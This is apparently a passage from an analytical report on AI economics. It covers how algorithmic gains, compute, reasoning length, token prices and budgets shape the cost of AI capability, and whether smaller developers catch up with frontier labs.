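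Gains at a fixed amount of compute were also substantial. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using the earlier version of the paper, compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain when compute grows as it did historically with a 155-fold gain when compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second. However, nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, so a developer who already used them would have seen much less.

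The timing of recent progress better supports the case for algorithms. Developers had the transformer by 2017 and the Chinchilla rule by 2022, yet the training compute needed for a given score kept falling several-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, by both Ho's and MIRI's estimates. Epoch AI's essay on the drivers of progress adds that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which old scale-dependent inventions can't explain. The essay suggests that better data is the more likely cause, so this is stronger evidence against compute as the driver than for algorithms.

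The same timing limits how far the retraining experiments apply to prices. Gundlach and colleagues' price data start in April 2024, when nearly all the models on sale were transformers. The switch from LSTMs to transformers, which accounts for 72% of the training gains in the retraining experiments, therefore accounts for essentially none of the threefold yearly remainder in the price data.

The gains from newer methods may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two studies in which its advantage grows with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, since the performance it produces levels off much lower in small models than in larger ones. The benefit of data filtering may instead shrink as compute grows,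 and Forethought cites a paper claiming that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

According to Forethought, progress should slow if compute stops growing, because known methods would stop gaining value from scale. But developers would by then have budgets large enough that methods that looked useless in small tests might work. The past rate of progress is little help in estimating how many such methods there are, so Forethought makes no simple forecast.

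### Why percentage shares mislead

When drivers multiply, each driver's share of the total depends on the size of the others. The remainder in the price split, which is the estimate of technical progress, is almost identical for the two exams, at 3.2 and 3.3. As a share of the total fall in logs, it is 70% for GPQA Diamond and 48% for AIME, because the competition factor is larger for AIME. The lower share for AIME therefore does not indicate less technical progress in mathematics.

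When drivers also depend on one another, the share of the gain credited to each changes with the order in which they arrived. Suppose a new design is equivalent to 10 times more compute at a small budget and 1,000 times more at a budget a million times larger. Together, the design and the larger budget are equivalent to 10⁹ times the original compute. The design is credited with a factor of 10 if it came first and 1,000 if the larger budget did.

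| Order | Credit to the new design | Credit to compute | Design's share in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New design first, then more compute | 10 | 10⁸ | 11% |
| More compute first, then the new design | 1,000 | 10⁶ | 33% |

Both rows describe the same two models. Averaging the rows, as in a Shapley value calculation, gives 22%, but this average doesn't predict what would happen without either driver.

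Sometimes one of the orders is impossible. With its weights stored at 4 bits, the 2025 model, gpt-oss-120B, takes up about 60 gigabytes, while the Quadro RTX 6000 from Saad-Falcon's 2023 pairing has 24 gigabytes of memory. The model could not run on that chip in the same way, so nobody can measure the gain from changing only the model there. The extra memory was needed to run the better model and was also an improvement in itself.

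Whether the gains from data and model recipes look independent also depends on the unit of measurement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han call them mostly independent because adding one effect for each explains 88% of the variation in their benchmark scores. But the same gains overlapped heavily when converted into compute, so effects that add in benchmark points don't necessarily multiply in compute.

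Without better chips, the price of the best-value open-weight models would probably still have fallen by a factor of about three each year, provided that the other gains didn't depend on those chips. The price data can't show how much prices would have fallen without larger training runs, because the gains attributed to other drivers include distillation, which needs a large model to copy.

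## Does cheaper capability make the most capable systems cheaper?

Cheaper capability has not so far made the most capable systems cheaper. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, finds that the cost of running a benchmark on the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark, while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell several-fold a year.

The cost of a given level of performance can fall while the cost of running the best model rises, because the best model keeps changing. Suppose the price of inference falls by a factor of 10, but the next record takes 100 times as much inference. Running the new best model then costs 10 times as much as running the old one did. At the low end of the published ranges, last year's record performance now costs a fifth of what it did then, and this year's costs three times what last year's did then. This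 year's record performance therefore costs 15 times as much as last year's does today.

The range of 3 to 18 is rough because the data include only seven record-setting models for GPQA Diamond and five each for AIME and SWE-bench Verified. Better results also don't always cost more. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's highest-scoring run cost about half as much as its lowest-scoring one because it used a better harness.

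Across all the models in the data, including ordinary ones, the cost of running a benchmark also stayed flat or rose, because developers used the savings to offer larger models that reason for longer. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified hardly changed, though some models cost thousands of dollars to test.

### How much of the progress came from higher spending

If the best models cost more each year, some of their progress may come from spending rather than better technology. To find out how much, Gundlach and colleagues fitted two equations to each benchmark:

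**logit(score) = a + b × date**

**logit(score) = a + b × date + c × ln(cost of running the benchmark)**

In the equation without cost, b is the yearly improvement in scores across all models, while adding cost makes it the yearly improvement among models that cost the same to run. If b drops when cost is added, part of the overall improvement coincided with higher running costs.

| Benchmark | Models | Yearly trend | Yearly trend at a fixed cost | Data points |
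|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Price-performance frontier | 1.30 | 0.68 | 53 |
| GPQA Diamond | Record-setters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Price-performance frontier | 1.10 | 0.89 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Record-setters | 1.00 | 0.77 | 5 |
| AIME | Price-performance frontier | 2.60 | 2.20 | 42 |
| AIME | Record-setters | 2.50 | 3.30 | 5 |

On the price-performance frontier for GPQA Diamond, holding cost fixed cuts the trend by 48%. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the full trend, but to 66% at a fixed cost. The cut is only 19% for SWE-bench Verified and 15% for AIME.

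Among the seven record-setters on GPQA Diamond, the trend stays at 1.00. Seven models are too few to conclude from this that higher spending contributed nothing to the records. The same test on the five AIME record-setters implies that spending more lowers the score, probably because the sample is so small. The result for the 53 points on the price-performance frontier is better evidence, but it too is only a correlation, and expensive models also tend to differ from cheap ones in their training.

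Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the best score available under several spending limits. On GPQA Diamond, scores under these limits had levelled off by late 2025. On AIME, scores rose about as fast with small budgets as with large ones, and at one point a model that cost 10 cents to run matched the score of a $1 model from three months earlier.

### Whether longer reasoning stays expensive

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because AIME and SWE-bench Verified scores benefited more from reinforcement learning, which does not directly make a model more expensive to run. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that reinforcement learning raises the cost indirectly, by teaching models to make good use of much longer answers.

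Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the earlier Sonnet model that he assumes it was built on. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through them. The distance from the earlier model up to that line is the reasoning model's gain with answers of the same length, and the rest of its gain comes from writing more.

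| Test | Gain at the same length, in points | Gain from longer answers, in points | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| AIME practice papers | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the earlier model's. These results come from one pair of models, and Ord could not test how the split changes across generations of reasoning models.

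In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord then asks whether developers could avoid long answers by doing more reinforcement learning. On OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helped about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times (100 × 100) as much reinforcement learning.

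Increasing reinforcement learning was still cheap at first because developers had used so little of it. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase takes it from 1% to 10% of the compute used for training on text, which raises the total training cost by about 9%. Getting the same benefit from longer answers would roughly triple the cost of every answer. But once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as training on text, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord concludes that most further gains from reinforcement learning will require longer answers. A developer can spread the cost of training over more answers as it gains customers, but it has to pay for the extra length of each one.

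In a February 2026 reply to Ord for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain agrees that hard new tasks often require long and expensive answers, but doubts that they stay expensive. By his rough estimate, the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. If a job costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, it would cost $5,000 to $10,000 after a year and $500 to $2,000 after two. At those rates, a 30-fold increase in cost would be reversed in about one and a half to two years.

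Denain also thinks Ord's figure of 10,000 is based on too little data. OpenAI's charts have few points, and the slope depends on the training method. In one study, a newer reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much from extra compute as an older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1.

He acknowledges weaknesses in his estimate. Distilled models do especially well on benchmarks and are more likely to fail elsewhere, so the cost of real work may fall more slowly. Models below a certain size also probably can't handle long, varied tasks, however well developers train them.

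The two arguments mostly concern different buyers. Ord's applies to a buyer who always wants the newest level of capability and so keeps paying for the longest answers, while Denain's applies to one whose needs stay the same. The AIME results favour Denain on how long the extra cost of long answers lasts. In Ord's pair of models, longer answers supplied 92% of the gain when reasoning first appeared, yet in Gundlach and colleagues' data, progress at a fixed cost was only 15% slower than progress overall. The cost of long reasoning may have fallen soon after it became available, though the two studies cover different models.

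### The cost of a model compared with a person

An expensive model can still cost less than a person doing the same work. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates that a model costs about 3% as much as human labour on tasks at its 50% time horizon. This horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

Suppose a model has a time horizon of five hours, and a person who could do a five-hour task earns $100 an hour. The person costs $500, so at 3% of the human cost, the model costs $15 per attempt. The model fails half the time, so each solved task costs $30, or 6% of the human cost, if attempts are independent and failures are obvious.

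Failures are rarely obvious in a five-hour task. If a person spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, that adds $25 per attempt and brings the cost of a solved task to $80, or 16% of the $500 cost of having a person do it. If retrying would not fix the model's failures, and a person has to do the task after one failed attempt, the average cost is $15 + $25 + half of $500, or $290. That is a saving of 42%, compared with 97% if only the model's $15 attempt is counted. Halving the model's price would save another $7.50, while reducing its failure rate from a half to a quarter would save $125.

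The 3% also depends on the spending limit testers set for a model. Testers often give a model enough tokens for its success rate to stop rising. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, points out that the reported score then reflects a high level of spending. A buyer who used fewer tokens might get almost the same result for less.

On harder, more open-ended work, the ratio can go above 100%. The Decoder describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which a person gets more done per dollar than an AI agent. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. In METR's earlier tests, agents often beat people on simple, cheap tasks but fell behind as budget and difficulty grew.

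The rising cost of running frontier models does not necessarily make AI less competitive with people. If a new model costs three times as much but handles tasks that take a person three times as long, the ratio of its cost to the person's stays at 3%. The ratio rises only when the model's cost grows faster than the time a person would need. This happens on benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, where the questions stay the same while the record-setting models cost more to run.

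### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

*The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending and tracks what American firms pay for AI. The average price per million tokens fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September.

Part of this fall came from price cuts, including an 80% cut to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Customers also moved to cheaper models, and the share of usage going to frontier models fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. That shift lowers the average price even if no model's price changes. If frontier tokens cost $1.20 and others cost 40 cents, for example, the average would fall from 82 to 76 cents. The 41% figure therefore overstates how much model prices fell overall, and it is measured from a peak.

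Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* that total spending was rising. According to an index from the data firm Silicon Data, token prices had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, but spending on language models had doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. Analysts at the consultancy Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number of tokens used grew by 450%. Half the price and 5.5 times the tokens make the total bill 2.75 times as large.

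Whether a lower price raises total spending depends on how strongly usage responds. If usage grows in proportion to price^(−e), spending changes in proportion to

**price^(1 − e)**

where e is the elasticity of demand. Suppose the price halves:

| Elasticity (e) | Usage | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 0.7 times as much |
| 1 | 2 times as much | The same |
| 2 | 4 times as much | 2 times as much |

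A price cut raises spending only when the elasticity is above 1. This usually requires a large amount of work that was not worth doing at the old price. A firm that uses AI only to summarise a fixed number of contracts will pay less after the cut. But if it could also use AI to check every email or write thousands of software tests, the cut might make all of that worthwhile at once.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calls this an example of the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines began to use it more efficiently.

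Bain's figures would imply an elasticity of about 2.5 if the lower price alone caused the extra usage. But models also improved during the year, and firms would have used more of them even at the old price. Bain's analysts say that companies upgraded to new models instead of keeping the savings, gave AI more ambitious tasks, and used more tokens per query. The true elasticity is therefore probably below 2.5, and whether it is above 1 can't be determined from these figures.

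Budgets also limit how far spending can rise. Uber used up its AI budget for the year in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. The 1% of Ramp's customers that spend the most cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August 2026, to about $7,200 a month. Roytburg reports that these firms account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. But one month is too short to show that total spending has peaked, and OpenAI says its business revenue grew by 32% from June to July.

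### Who gains when training gets more efficient

Efficiency gains lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They also raise the performance a given budget can achieve, which they call the performance effect. If efficiency improves fourfold, a model that cost $100 million to train now costs $25 million, so more developers can afford to match it. A large developer that still spends $100 million can now train a model that would previously have cost $400 million.

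Pilz and colleagues infer that large investors will usually discover new capabilities first and keep their lead while older capabilities spread. Their basic model assumes that every developer's budget stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and that developers can use only models they train themselves. When they relax these assumptions, growing budgets and secret methods widen the lead, while open-weight models and paid access let people use models they could not afford to train.

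The lead lasts only if extra performance remains useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now adds almost no useful accuracy. Once the leader reaches such a ceiling, each efficiency gain brings the others closer. Direct competition can have the opposite effect, because in fields such as trading or litigation the side with even a slight advantage may take all the gains.

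### Whether small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will close much of the gap even without a ceiling on usefulness. They imagine one developer who always spends $1,000 on a training run and another who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times more each year. Chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold for both. The loss depends on effective compute C:

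**L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)**

Effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year on the fixed budget and 14-fold on the growing one. If $1 initially buys 10¹⁷ FLOP, as they assume, the formula gives these values for the loss above the floor of 1.7:

| Years | Growing budget | Loss above the floor, $1,000 budget | Loss above the floor, growing budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
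| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | over $100 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

The gap peaks after about three years and then shrinks, because the larger developer has little loss left to remove. With the smaller exponent from Kaplan's scaling law, the peak comes after about 10 years. Nobody could afford the budget in the last row, but a leader that stopped raising its budget before reaching it would lose its advantage slightly sooner.

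Most people buy access to models instead of training them, so the paper also considers a user who pays a fixed price per token. It assumes this user can afford a model 9 times larger each year, based on the slowest fall in token prices that Cottier and colleagues found. Under compute-optimal training, a model 10 times larger takes 100 times the compute to train, so the user catches up with the best model much faster than the $1,000 developer does. But a fixed price per token does not limit the length of an answer, so this version leaves out the cost of longer answers, which is Ord's concern.

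The evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between the best model overall and the best one priced at 50 cents to $1 per million tokens shrank markedly. When the researchers compared the best models with models of a fixed size, the gap stayed the same or grew. They also doubt that their argument applies to models trained with reinforcement learning or on their own synthetic data, since it assumes every model learns to predict the same fixed body of human text.

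*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same authors, shows how much the conclusion depends on the measure of performance. It proves that if the measure rises with compute and has an upper limit, the performance gap between a slowly growing budget and a fast-growing one eventually shrinks to zero. Without an upper limit, the gap generally closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow.

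In the table, for example, the difference in loss is tiny after 20 years, but the smaller developer still has about 50 times as much loss above the floor as the larger one, up from 7 times after 10 years. Whether the gap is closing or widening therefore depends on whether the difference or the ratio matters.

Long tasks can turn a small difference in accuracy into a large difference in usefulness. Suppose a task consists of n steps, and a model gets each one wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The longest task it can finish with probability q has about

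**n = −ln(q)/ε**

steps. At q = 50%, a model that is right 99% of the time per step can handle about 69 steps, while one that is right 99.9% of the time can handle about 690. Their accuracy differs by less than one percentage point, but one has a time horizon ten times as long.

The forecasts therefore differ mainly in what they assume about returns to scale. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep their advantage as long as more investment keeps improving useful performance. The "meek models" argument assumes that each further increase in compute adds less to the performance that matters. Both forecasts also depend on efficiency gains spreading. Fogelson and colleagues note that secrecy about methods could greatly delay catch-up, but that others would still catch up eventually on measures with an upper limit if some progress were shared.

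They give the example of two software engineers. One checks the code after every few hours' worth of work and wants each piece to be correct. Success cannot exceed 100%, so as models improve, this engineer will have less and less reason to pay for the best one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project, so a larger model may always be worth more to them.
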